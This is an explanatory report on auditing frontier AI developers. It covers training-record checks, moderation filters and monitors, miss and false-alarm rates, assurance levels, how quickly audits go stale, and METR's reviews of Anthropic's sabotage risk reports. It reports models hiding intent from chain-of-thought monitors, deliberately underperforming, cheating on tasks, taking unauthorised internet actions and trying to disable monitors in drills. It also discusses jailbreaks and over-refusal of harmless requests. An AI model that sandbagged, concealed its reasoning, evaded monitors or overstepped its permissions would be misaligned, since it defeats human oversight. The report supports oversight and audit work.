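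For Model K, a testable version would be, "From 1 March to 31 May, no automated grader received the model's chain of thought in any run of reinforcement learning." The auditor first uses the computing records to list the runs and finds 40, which used 600 grader versions. She uses a program to search all 600 for any that could receive the full transcript, then reads the code of those it finds. She also checks what the graders received, because the code may not have worked as intended. In a trial run, she inserts a nonsense phrase into the model's reasoning and looks for it in the grader's input.

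Suppose a company claims that no grader saw its model's reasoning during training. If the company kept every grader's inputs and none contains any reasoning, the auditor reports that the claim is supported. If one grader received full transcripts for nine days in April, she reports that the claim is unsupported, even if the engineers made an honest mistake and corrected it. She should also report how many of the model's attempts that grader scored, because readers will care whether it was a hundred or ten million.

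Suppose that 38 runs are clean but the company deleted the inputs for the other two. Even if the code for those two looks correct and the engineers say nothing went wrong, the finding for the whole period is undetermined. Otherwise, a company could hide a problem by deleting the files that would reveal it. The auditor can still report that the evidence supports the claim for 38 runs and name the two she could not check.

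Even a finding that the claim is supported is narrow. The engineers could still have trained the model on nicer-looking reasoning, which might make the monitors useless even though the claim is true. The auditor would discover that training only by also reviewing the log of interventions.

### Does this evidence show that a model is safe?

Critics can object that no accepted science connects these records to the chance of a disaster. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) list assumptions behind AI evaluations, such as that testers have thought of all the important threats, that the test tasks represent real dangers well, and that testers have found the full extent of the model's abilities. They conclude that many of these assumptions cannot yet be well justified, and want regulators to make developers state and defend them. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model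 is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very hard to make sure that results are a good guide to behavior outside the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford University, calls the situation "a mess" and says that results get less reliable as testers move from single models to groups of agents.

Apollo concedes much of this. It says nobody knows how to test correctly for a scheming model, even with perfect access, because nobody has yet seen one emerge in the wild. But it argues that evaluators cannot develop the science without access to real training runs, so developers should start by sharing small slices of data or old runs and share more as the methods improve. That is a good reason to begin, but it also means that early audits will be partly research, and their readers should know this.

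Advocates can also reply that, as with safeguards, an auditor can establish what a company did in training without settling how dangerous the model is. The findings can undermine an argument that the model is safe, even though they can't prove that it is. For example, a developer whose safety case relies on reading the model's reasoning would need a new argument if the auditor found that training had rewarded the model for making its reasoning look innocent. That would be true even if little were known about the probability of a catastrophe.

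## How would auditors test output monitoring and inference-time moderation?

After releasing a model, the developer relies on filters and monitors to stop misuse and harmful behaviour that training did not prevent. An auditor can test these safeguards by following one request through the running system. Suppose a user with a new account asks how to make a dangerous virus easier to grow. The developer has several chances to stop the request or find it later.

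| Point | What happens | Can it stop the answer? | What the auditor can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account check | The company decides what the user may ask for | Yes | Apply for special access with weak credentials |
| Input filter | A classifier scores the request | Yes | Send prohibited and harmless requests, in several languages and as images |
| Model | The model answers or refuses | Yes | Send the same requests with the filters off |
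| Output filter | Another classifier reads the answer | Yes | Feed it harmful answers prepared in advance |
| Log | The system records the request and each filter's decision | No | Send requests at known times and look for them in the log |
| Later review | Software or staff examine flagged conversations | No | Check when staff read each alert, and judge a sample again |
| Account action | The company warns, restricts or bans the user | Only future answers | Follow selected alerts to their outcome |

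The auditor needs to test each safeguard separately as well as the whole system. If a model refuses almost every harmful request, its output filter rarely receives anything to block, so nobody would notice that the filter was broken until someone tricked the model into answering.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a system of this kind. A fast classifier scans every conversation for sensitive topics in biology, chemistry and hacking. It passes what it flags to a slower model, which reasons about the content and blocks high-risk answers. For riskier uses, OpenAI also monitors the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing an answer. If the activations suggest a harmful answer is coming, the system stops sending text to the user until a separate check finishes. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI trains these classifiers separately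 for each one, and an auditor could not apply last year's results to a new model.

Later review cannot take back an answer the user has already read, but how much this matters depends on the danger. OpenAI thinks someone trying to make a known biological weapon would probably need repeated help over many steps, so it worries less about a single answer that gets past one safeguard. Banning that person after the third question could still do some good. But a review an hour later would be too late to stop an AI agent from deleting a hospital's records.

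OpenAI has a separate monitor for agents that go beyond what the user wanted. It reads the agent's reasoning and actions while the agent works, and can pause or end the conversation. OpenAI warns that an agent can take harmful actions before the monitor stops it. An auditor could have an agent start a forbidden action in a sealed test environment, then count how many more steps it completes before the monitor intervenes.

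### What to measure

The miss rate is the share of harmful requests that get through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless ones that the filter flags. Both depend on the filter's threshold. Suppose a filter scores each request from 0 to 100, blocks everything above 70, and misses 5% of harmful requests. Raising the threshold to 80 would halve the false alarms but let through 12% of harmful requests. A company with many customer complaints might raise the threshold in March and lower it in April, and an auditor who tested only in June would not see the change. Auditors should therefore obtain the history of threshold changes, check who approved each one, and rerun the same test at every threshold the company used.

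A miss rate also describes only the traffic that reaches the filter. If a filter stops 99% of the harmful requests it receives but covers only 70% of traffic, it stops about 69% of all harmful requests, and fewer if attackers move to the uncovered part. OpenAI discloses such gaps in its agent monitoring. It does not apply the monitor to Chat Completions, a programming interface where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time. For some requests through another interface, the monitor can raise an alert but cannot link the requests or pause the conversation. The auditor should report the coverage and traffic volume of each interface.

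Response time is harder to measure fairly. When Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test at the UK AI Security Institute, the institute contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering it. A complete measure would also include the time before discovery, as with Anthropic's break-ins.

The company also has to use these figures. The Cloud Security Alliance asks auditors to confirm that security metrics guide decisions to release a model or roll it back to an earlier version. If misses had risen for several months and no manager had discussed the increase, the auditor would report a failure even if the measurements were accurate.

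### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Suppose the auditor sends 3,000 prohibited requests and the filter stops them all. By the same calculation as for the release approvals, she can claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 0.1%, which still allows up to about 1,000 misses in a million attempts.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble what attackers will send. If the auditor tried 100 variations on each of 30 methods, and the filter usually stops either every variation of a method or none, she has effectively run only about 30 independent tests. She can then claim only that fewer than about 10% of such methods work.

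Real attackers also change a request until it works, then reuse it and may share it with others. Once an attacker has found a reliable method, the miss rate for their requests is close to 100%, whatever rate the auditor measured. The auditor should therefore also hire skilled attackers and report how long they needed to find such a method.

### Finding 100 harmful requests among 100 million

Suppose users send 100 million requests in a day, of which 100 are harmful. A filter catches 95 of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. That produces about 100,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alert in 1,000 is for a harmful request.

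If each reviewer can read 200 alerts a day, the company needs about 500 reviewers. With only 50, it can read a tenth of the alerts, and if it picks them at random it will find nine or ten of the 95 harmful requests. Auditors should therefore test reviewer capacity as a control. They can compare the number of alerts raised with the number read, and check how long staff spent on each. A reviewer who clears 1,000 alerts in an eight-hour day spends less than 30 seconds on each and is probably missing things.

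A second automated check can reduce the reviewers' work. Suppose it forwards 95% of the harmful requests and only 1% of the false alarms. The reviewers then receive about 1,090 alerts, which six people could read in a day. But the system now misses about 10 of the 100 harmful requests instead of five. An auditor who tested only the first filter would overstate the protection, so she should ask for the combined miss rate of both stages. OpenAI reports the performance of its two-stage system this way.

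If the filter blocks requests automatically, the company doesn't need reviewers to do it, but false alarms leave 100,000 harmless requests unanswered every day.

### Published tests of safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, measures how long attackers take to break a model's safeguards. The institute's experts looked for universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of prohibited request, and found one in every system they tested. Breaking one model's safeguards against biological misuse took 10 minutes with a publicly known method. A model released six months later took more than seven hours and required a new method, so defences can be much better at another company or in another product generation. This comparison covers only two models, so it does not show how fast the whole industry is improving.

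The institute also found that the same model's safeguards could be much easier to break outside biology, and that some recent systems could be broken with basic, widely available methods. More capable models were hardly any more resistant to attack, and the institute attributes differences in protection mostly to how much effort companies put into their defences. This supports the case for audits, because customers cannot infer from a model's abilities that its safeguards are good.

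OpenAI published results for GPT-6 Astra from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. SecureBio sent the model some requests that it should refuse and others that were harmless. Astra refused 82.9% of the prohibited requests, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of the harmless ones, up from 1%. The 17.1% of prohibited requests that Astra did not refuse were not necessarily all dangerous failures, because SecureBio noted in its earlier assessment of Sol that such answers can vary considerably in risk.

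Four private companies also attacked Astra's safeguards and were told which stage had blocked each attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated searches, which could use the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard rules, did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop hacking tools, and OpenAI added protections against them. An auditor who reads that outside testers found nothing should ask how much access and computing power they had. One part of OpenAI's search took an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on AI chips, which would strain most auditors' budgets.

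Comparisons between models can also mislead. On one set of biological attacks, without the production filters, Astra refused 97.3% and Sol 5.8%. OpenAI explains that software had designed the attacks to beat earlier models, so Sol's low score was expected. Half of the attacks came from a model that OpenAI had not used to generate Astra's training data, which makes Astra's score more convincing. The auditor would still want new attacks aimed at Astra.

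Single-question tests miss attacks that develop over a conversation. *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (Kumari) describes research that Anthropic published in November 2026. In one example, a user gradually presents a romance scam as help for a widowed relative. Anthropic recommends failing the model if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point in a simulated conversation. It also says that AI judges may rate a harmful answer as safe because the answer includes a warning, so the auditor should check some of their scores by hand.

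### Monitoring the developer's own agents

A developer's own agents may have access to code, computing clusters and unreleased models that customers cannot reach. OpenAI tightened its internal controls after the Hugging Face intrusion and now monitors all work in which Astra models use tools inside the company, including training and evaluations. The monitoring system pages staff who can stop the work.

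The auditor can check the computing cluster's records for jobs that the monitor did not cover. She can also run drills in which an agent in a sealed environment tries to switch off a monitor or copy protected files. The staff on call should not know the date. According to Kumari, OpenAI described similar tests of its own in October 2026, in which it tried its monitors on recorded and simulated incidents, including agents' attempts to evade or disable the monitors.

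A drill should measure both whether the monitor raised an alert and whether anyone responded. OpenAI's system gives each alert a priority, and only the highest-priority alerts page the security team. When OpenAI instructed Astra to carry out sabotage secretly in a test, the model had some success in avoiding those alerts. Sabotage that triggers only a lower-priority alert may be finished before anyone reviews the alert.

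### When a monitor weakens between models

A monitor that works well on one model may work badly on its successor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and had more control over what it wrote there.

OpenAI tested how well models can control their chains of thought by giving them instructions such as avoiding certain words while reasoning. Among chains of thought of similar length, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. A model that can reshape its reasoning on request might also be able to hide its intentions.

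The UK AI Security Institute found a similar increase. It also estimated that, without writing any reasoning, Astra could solve competition mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes, compared with under four minutes for Sol. The institute cautioned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. If the estimate is roughly right, Astra can do much more than Sol without leaving any reasoning for a monitor to read.

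To test what this meant for its monitors, OpenAI then told both models to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught Sol nearly every time, but caught Astra less than 11% of the time. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitor, which also had access to the models' actions, caught almost none of the cases from either model. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that secretly underperformed. This is also a problem for auditors who rely on capability tests.

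Seeing the model's actions helped monitors much more in tests of sabotage and hacking, where harmful actions are easier to recognise than a deliberately wrong answer. When OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy system, a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions detected every successful attack. OpenAI also found no evidence that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. Most of the worrying results come from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitor, so they are better evidence of what it can do than of what it tends to do.

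OpenAI released Astra partly because it behaved better than Sol in other tests. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, the monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. But the monitor relied on the chain of thought, which had become less informative. If it caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 40% of Astra's, the true numbers would be about 91 for Sol and 85 for Astra, only a slight improvement.

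Those detection rates are hypothetical. OpenAI has other evidence that does not depend on reading the model's reasoning. In especially hard hacking exercises with a decoy, Sol attacked the decoy 55.4% of the time and Astra never did. Still, an auditor should not accept fewer alerts as proof of better behaviour before retesting the monitor on the new model. A suitable criterion might require the monitor to catch at least 90% of planted misbehaviour by each new model before release. OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. An auditor could test that promise if OpenAI specified the limit as a number.

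Astra's design raised a related concern because it uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and could let a model do more of its reasoning internally. Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts feared other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. OpenAI is quite confident that the architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. A common standard would still help auditors, because a developer could not quietly lower its own requirement when a new model failed it.

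### Private conversations

The logs an auditor needs may contain users' medical questions, legal problems and business secrets. Some business customers require zero data retention, meaning the developer does not keep their requests or the answers. Filters can still block this traffic as it passes, but nobody can read the conversations later. OpenAI honors zero data retention when it monitors agents, so it cannot always explain in detail why it paused a conversation.

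The company could keep a log without any text, recording only the time, filter version, score and decision. The auditor could use it to check coverage, thresholds and response times, but not whether the filter made the right decisions. She could test the decisions by sending her own requests through a zero-retention account, though she would learn nothing about real attacks she had not thought of. OpenAI lets business customers receive the monitor's alerts, so a customer such as a bank could also keep its own records and show them to the auditor.

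If the developer keeps conversations, it could encrypt them so that the auditor and a privacy officer must both agree to open one. Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI to summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share directly. This protects users better than letting the auditor read the conversations, but a summary may omit details the auditor needs.

Reading conversations at random would invade people's privacy for little benefit. If 100 requests in 100 million are harmful, a random sample of 500 has about a 0.05% chance of including one. The auditor would learn more from flagged conversations and from those that scored just below the threshold for flagging.

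Privacy advocates could still object that storing conversations for auditors leaves more data for hackers to steal and courts to demand. The company could reduce that risk by keeping the filter's decisions for a year but deleting the text of flagged conversations after 90 days. The auditor would then have to visit every quarter, which would cost more.

### Lawful speech

Audits of moderation could also lead to control of lawful speech. A government that could not legally order a company to block a political argument might pressure the auditors it accredits to demand stricter filters. Even without such pressure, the company has a reason to block too much, because one question about a weapon that gets past the filter could cause a scandal, while a student whose harmless question is blocked will probably give up.

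Supporters can reply that the auditor checks the rules but does not write them, and that the criteria could cover only severe dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks. This is only partly reassuring, because Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm, where safeguards affect much more of ordinary conversation. Even narrow rules can restrict lawful questions. For example, OpenAI blocks some help with legitimate laboratory work for ordinary users but allows it for organisations it has vetted.

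A better protection is to count wrongful blocks as failures too. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score well on a test of refusals, but it would fail people who need support. Anthropic therefore recommends measuring unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers, according to Kumari. An auditor could set a limit on each and publish the topics of the harmless requests the filter blocked. Readers could then see whether the filter blocked one side of a political debate more often.

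The auditor should examine account bans in the same way, since OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool". She could check whether the company tells banned users the reason and lets them appeal, and how often those appeals succeed. If the company reverses a third of the bans that users appeal, it is probably banning people on too little evidence.

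## How much confidence does an audit give, and for how long?

An auditor who spends three weeks questioning a model and one who spends a year inside the company could both report finding no serious problems. The second audit deserves much more trust, but a reader who sees only the conclusion cannot tell which kind of audit produced it. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) and want every audit report to state its level.

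| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years for the lead auditor | Continuous |
| Access | Black-box, with signed statements from managers and some documents | Grey-box to the main systems, with samples of logs, computing records and past incidents | White-box to all models, with authority to examine any system or decision | Tamper-evident logs, and inspections of buildings at short notice |
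| Methods | Run private tests and brief attacks, interview key staff | Repeat some of the company's tests, attack at length, compare audited and deployed models | Monitor models and computing automatically, review major decisions as managers make them | Verify the hardware, use several independent teams, attack the auditors' own checks |
| Can detect | Dangers that standard tests bring out, glaring gaps in documents | Sloppy practice, selective reporting of good results | Most concealment, large secret training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret runs |
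| Cannot detect | Well-hidden abilities, undisclosed models, any intentional concealment | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion among several parties | Entirely new methods of evasion |
| Estimated cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Forecast readiness | Already possible | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

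The forecasts date from January 2026, and those for the three higher levels assume new investment. Brundage and colleagues give the costs "with very high uncertainty". They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leaders, such as companies that in the past year built a system within three months of the state of the art.

An audit at a low level can give only limited confidence that a model's safeguards work, but it can still show that they don't. If an auditor gets Model K to explain how to grow a dangerous virus on her first afternoon of testing, she can report that its safeguards failed without any further access.

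### Trusting the company

In a three-week AAL-1 audit of Model K, the auditor can send dangerous requests with the filters on and off and observe how the model responds. For most other facts, she depends on the managers' signed statements about how they trained it. If they say that the company is not developing a more dangerous model, she cannot check. She can conclude only that three weeks of standard tests produced no evidence of the danger she was looking for. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that people in some other professions would not call this an audit, but they include it because it provides better evidence than a self-assessment.

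AAL-2 is meant to be equivalent to accountants' reasonable assurance. At this level, the auditor relies mainly on evidence she has gathered herself. If the company ran a test ten times and reported only the best result, she would probably find out by repeating the test and reading the logs. But she still assumes that her samples are typical and that nobody is trying to deceive her, so she would probably miss a secret project run on computers she didn't know about.

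To rule out deception, an auditor has to establish that nobody has hidden anything important, which Brundage and colleagues call the completeness problem. She can find a large secret training run by accounting for the company's chips, but this will not reveal whether an employee has carried a model's weights out of the building on a USB stick.

AAL-4 auditors would therefore combine many kinds of evidence. The chips would produce signed records of their identity and settings, and inspectors would take some of them apart to look for tampering. Staff could earn a reward for reporting hidden computers or stolen weights. Several teams would check the company separately, so it would have to fool all of them. Brundage and colleagues borrow this standard from arms control, and think the United States and China might need it to trust each other's promises on AI safety. They add that auditors will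 eventually have to plan for AI systems that try to undermine an audit.

### What auditors can see, and how developers protect secrets

An auditor with black-box access sends requests to the model and reads its answers. Grey-box access lets her see some of what happens inside the model, such as the probability it gave to each possible answer. With white-box access, she can examine everything, including the weights, and retrain a copy.

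Suppose an auditor asks Model K which of four ingredients a nerve agent requires, and it picks a wrong one. With black-box access, she sees only the wrong answer. With grey-box access, she might also see that the model gave the wrong ingredient a probability of 46% and the right one 45%, so it was close to answering correctly. With white-box access, she could retrain a copy on a few chemistry problems and see whether it then answers correctly.

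The boundaries between terms such as "black-box" and "grey-box" access are blurred. Brundage and colleagues classify a model's chain of thought as grey-box information in their glossary, but their AAL-1 auditor receives it along with black-box access. An audit report should therefore list what the auditor could see.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, treat information and time as separate from access to the model. An evaluator might be able to inspect the weights but know nothing about the training data, or have only four days to inspect them. They report that outside evaluators often get days rather than weeks, which leaves little time to design new tests or repeat a test that gave a surprising result. The EU's code of practice requires "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues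 suggest black-box access for minor updates, and white-box access for models much more capable than their predecessors or when the decision to release depends on the result.

Deeper access creates risks for the developer. An evaluator who sees the model's probabilities may be able to infer its size and design, and one who works for several developers could accidentally carry trade secrets from one to another.

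Companies already take precautions against leaks of sensitive information when they buy one another. Lawyers and accountants read the most sensitive files in a "clean room", and the people who see them take no part in decisions where the information would give their side an advantage. A developer could also give the auditor an account that expires, log every file she opens, and split the work so that no auditor sees everything. If the developer still refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count the refusal against it (an "adverse inference").

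The auditor also has to keep her test questions secret from the developer. A secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer chip, can protect both sides by running her test on the developer's model without showing either party the other's material. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only with small models that were not in commercial use. A zero-knowledge proof would instead let a developer prove mathematically that a statement about its model is true without revealing anything else. The two sides have to choose the statement in advance, so an auditor could not use the proof to follow up on something odd. These proofs also currently take too much computing to use on large models.

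### How quickly an annual report ages

A SOC 2 Type 2 examination often covers twelve months, and the auditor then needs time to write the report. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the length of tasks that AI models can complete, measured by the time a person would need, has been doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months previously. If the four-month trend continues, that length grows eightfold over a twelve-month audit period, and about elevenfold by the time a report comes out two months later.

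| Months since the audit period began | Growth if the length doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.8-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 12 (the period ends) | 8-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 14 (the auditor issues the report) | 11-fold | 4-fold |
| 26 (the next annual report replaces it) | 91-fold | 13-fold |

In Anthropic's own examples, the length of software tasks its models can do grew even faster than doubling every four months. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could do tasks that take people about four minutes. Two years later, Claude Opus 4.6 could do tasks that take people 12 hours, which is 180 times as long. Doubling every four months would have made them 64 times as long.

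These figures describe the newest models. Model K does not improve while its weights stay the same, although people may find better ways to use it. The danger is that customers will apply last year's audit to this year's model.

The measurements are also rough. Anthropic writes of tasks that models can "reliably" complete, but METR, whose benchmark Anthropic cites, counts a model as able to do tasks of a given length if it succeeds half the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR (2026) estimated that length at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to over 20. In March, METR (2026) said that it had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and that other reasonable fits to the data would lower recent models' results by up to 35%. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*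 reports similar exponential trends in other fields, but from different starting levels.

Anthropic concedes that growth could slow, for instance if chips or electricity run short, though it thinks this unlikely and has seen no sign of it so far. And a model that can do tasks eleven times as long is not necessarily eleven times as dangerous.

Some audit findings go out of date much faster than others. A rule that two managers must approve every copy of the weights protects against thieves and careless staff, and it works about as well after a new model arrives. But a sealed test environment has to contain the model itself. If an auditor found in January that no model could escape, she still knows little about whether a later model could, if it can work on the problem for eleven times as long.

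The company could shorten the audit period to three months, so that a report issued two months later would lag by a factor of about 2.4. But the auditor would then see less of how the controls work over time. If the company reviews possible threats once a quarter, she would have only one review to examine and could not tell whether staff normally do these reviews properly.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) gives direct evidence of how well audit results hold up over time. To study bias in language models, Facchini asked models from five providers to decide how much to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university, and repeated the audit over 13 months. Of the four models audited in September 2025, providers had retired two a year later and withdrawn a third from the interface that the audit used. The fourth had kept its name, but its preference for founders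 from elite universities had shrunk to about four-fifths of its original size. Every model in every round favoured those founders, so the general finding remained true even though the original measurements were out of date.

Facchini also found that providers promised between zero and six months' notice of such changes, and failed to give the promised notice in both cases that could be checked. New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year. Safety auditors would be in a better position because they could ask the developer which version was running and inspect its servers. But bias in investment decisions may change faster or slower than the ability to carry out a cyberattack, so they cannot infer from the study how long their own findings will last.

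### Different schedules for different risks

Brundage and colleagues propose examining each part of a company about as often as it changes. Once or twice a year, auditors would study things that change slowly, such as how managers make safety decisions, how the company responds to incidents, and whether staff feel able to raise concerns. A major training run, a release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review. Software would monitor settings that can change at any time, including filters and the tools a model may use. A lead auditor would combine the results.

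For Model K's developer, this might mean a six-week review of governance each January, a review of the training run in May, and another review before the release in August. If the model broke into another company's computers in October, the auditor would return at once and might reopen its favourable January conclusion about incident response.

It is hard to decide which changes are big enough to trigger a review. Financial auditors have rules of thumb for what counts as material, but Brundage and colleagues find no agreed equivalent for AI. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) proposes that auditors reassess a system when a change could materially affect their conclusion, and do more work when the risk is greater. This is sensible, but someone still has to judge whether each change qualifies, and the developer usually learns of the change first.

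Aviation regulators put the burden of proof on the company when an approved tool changes. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), a change to a software tool used to develop aircraft systems invalidates the tool's approval under the DO-330 standard unless the applicant shows that the approval still holds. The paper contrasts this with AI governance documents, which people treat as valid indefinitely unless someone objects. Under the aviation rule, an AI developer would have a reason to tell its auditor about changes early, but it would also have to pause or do extra work for many harmless ones.

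### Conclusions that lapse

An auditor who makes her findings conditional on Model K's weights and tools can set separate conditions for each finding, so that a change cancels only the findings it affects. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) develops a version of this idea in which each piece of evidence has a record of the exact configuration tested, an expiry date and a list of what it depends on. Srivastava, an independent researcher, has not yet tested whether the method improves decisions.

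An auditor might sign a report on Model K on 1 September, and the company might then let the model browse the web on 14 October.

| Conclusion in the September report | Conditions | Effect of adding web browsing |
|---|---|---|
| Model K completes about 12% of the hacking tasks | Same weights, and only the listed tools | Lapses |
| The filters stop at least 99% of test requests about biological weapons | Same filter settings, and the filters read all text that reaches the model | Uncertain until the auditor checks whether the filters read web pages |
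| Two managers approved every copy of the weights from March to August | None, because it describes the past | Stands |

The monitoring software compares the live settings with the listed conditions every hour. At 3 p.m. it finds a browser that is not on the list, and a public register marks the conclusion about hacking as suspended. The auditor reruns the 500 hacking tasks with the browser switched on, and Model K now completes 31% of them. The company had promised to add safeguards if the model completed more than 20%, so she does not renew the conclusion. The company can remove the browser, or add the safeguards and ask for a new test.

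The test takes her six days, during which customers use a configuration that nobody outside the company has checked, though they at least know this from the register. Under the aviation rule, the company would have had to run the test and show her the result before switching on the browser.

Such conditions cover only changes that somebody thought to list. If hackers discover a new way past the filters on 20 October, the 99% figure may become false even though the company has changed nothing. The conclusion therefore also needs an expiry date. Four months is a reasonable starting point for findings about what models can do, because if Anthropic's trend holds, the newest models would by then handle tasks twice as long. Findings about governance could last a year.

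### Cost, alerts and independence

Frequent audits are expensive. If a developer released four major models a year and paid $1 million for an AAL-2 audit of each, it would spend $4 million, roughly what Brundage and colleagues estimate for continuous oversight. They expect automation to lower the price, but think rising stakes may justify enough extra testing to cancel the saving. To reduce the burden on the developer's staff, Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to deal with evaluators and using standard terms so that nobody has to negotiate each visit separately.

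The NTIA, a US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, reported objections that required evaluations would cost smaller businesses the most and that evaluation standards were lacking. The cost is easier to justify for frontier developers, which can spend far more than $4 million training one model. A law that put every company using AI on the same audit schedule would be much harder to defend.

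Automated monitoring could also produce more alerts than the auditors can handle. Suppose a developer makes 300 changes a day and the software discards the 297 that affect no listed condition. If each of the remaining three takes half a day to investigate, they will occupy one and a half auditors full time. Brundage and colleagues advise auditors not to overreact to changes, and want companies to warn auditors of important ones in advance. The auditor could also agree with the company that small changes, such as moving a filter's threshold by one point, need no review.

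That exemption would be easy to abuse. In the earlier example of a filter that blocks everything scoring above 70, ten one-point increases would raise the threshold to 80 and the share of harmful requests it misses from 5% to 12%, without any single change triggering a review. The software should therefore compare each new setting with the one the auditor tested, rather than with the previous setting.

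An auditor who watches a system every day may end up helping to run it. For example, she might notice a badly configured filter and tell the engineers how to fix it. They might then start asking her opinion before each change, and after a few months stop checking the filters themselves because they expect her to catch any mistake. At the next annual review, she would have to judge settings she recommended and a monitoring system that depends on her.

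Brundage and colleagues want auditing firms to keep their audits strictly separate from consulting. In continuous monitoring, the auditor could report that a filter fails and leave the repair to the company, which would have its own monitors and keep staff on call. A different team could carry out the annual review. A data diode, which lets information flow in only one direction, could also help keep the roles separate, because the auditor could receive readings from the company's servers but could not send commands back. An auditor who saw a model attacking a hospital would have to call someone at the company who could stop it.

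## What have outside assessors done at AI developers so far?

Outside assessors working at OpenAI and Anthropic have read confidential documents, attacked the companies' monitoring systems and investigated a break-in by AI agents. They found errors and weaknesses that the companies had missed. None of these engagements amounted to a Type 2 audit, and the developer usually had some control over what the assessors could publish.

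### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's sabotage risk reports assess whether a model might act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, for example by corrupting safety research or escaping from the company's servers. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers the report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. From August to October 2025, a small METR team read the unredacted drafts and a critique by Anthropic staff. The team also asked Anthropic to confirm in writing a list of assumptions about the models and their training.

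Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the models' chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR also wanted to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but it had managed to interview only one by the time it published. That employee gave no substantially different account. One interview is weak evidence, and accountants do not accept people's answers as sufficient evidence on their own.

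METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low, but it thought Anthropic was overconfident about its tests. Training might have taught the model to recognise tests, or to leave bad intentions out of its written reasoning, without the model having to think about either in words. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. Anthropic addressed many of them in its report, and the final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor.

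The disagreements were sharper in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic claimed that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests, and METR rated its view of that claim as "uncertain". METR had seen the model cheat on 19 runs of its tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it had not checked the two models in the same way. METR reasoned that if Anthropic's tests had missed this kind of behaviour, they might have missed something worse.

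Anthropic based its judgement of Opus 4.6's research ability mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It reported that none of them believed better tools could enable the model to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. But three had originally called this likely, and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR pointed out that the follow-up might have pressured them. An auditor would also want to know whether Anthropic had followed up with the 11 who had said no.

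METR also found gaps in coverage. Anthropic privately told METR that a scan for training tasks that might reward power-seeking had failed on 4% of the tasks, though staff had done a basic check of those by hand. Anthropic monitored only 10% of the use of Claude Code, its programming agent, and METR recommended raising this to nearly 100%.

METR still agreed that the overall risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Evidence from after release mattered even more in May, when METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative answer. METR accepted the conclusion anyway because of evidence that had emerged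 since the model's release. An auditor asked for an opinion before the release would have had much less evidence.

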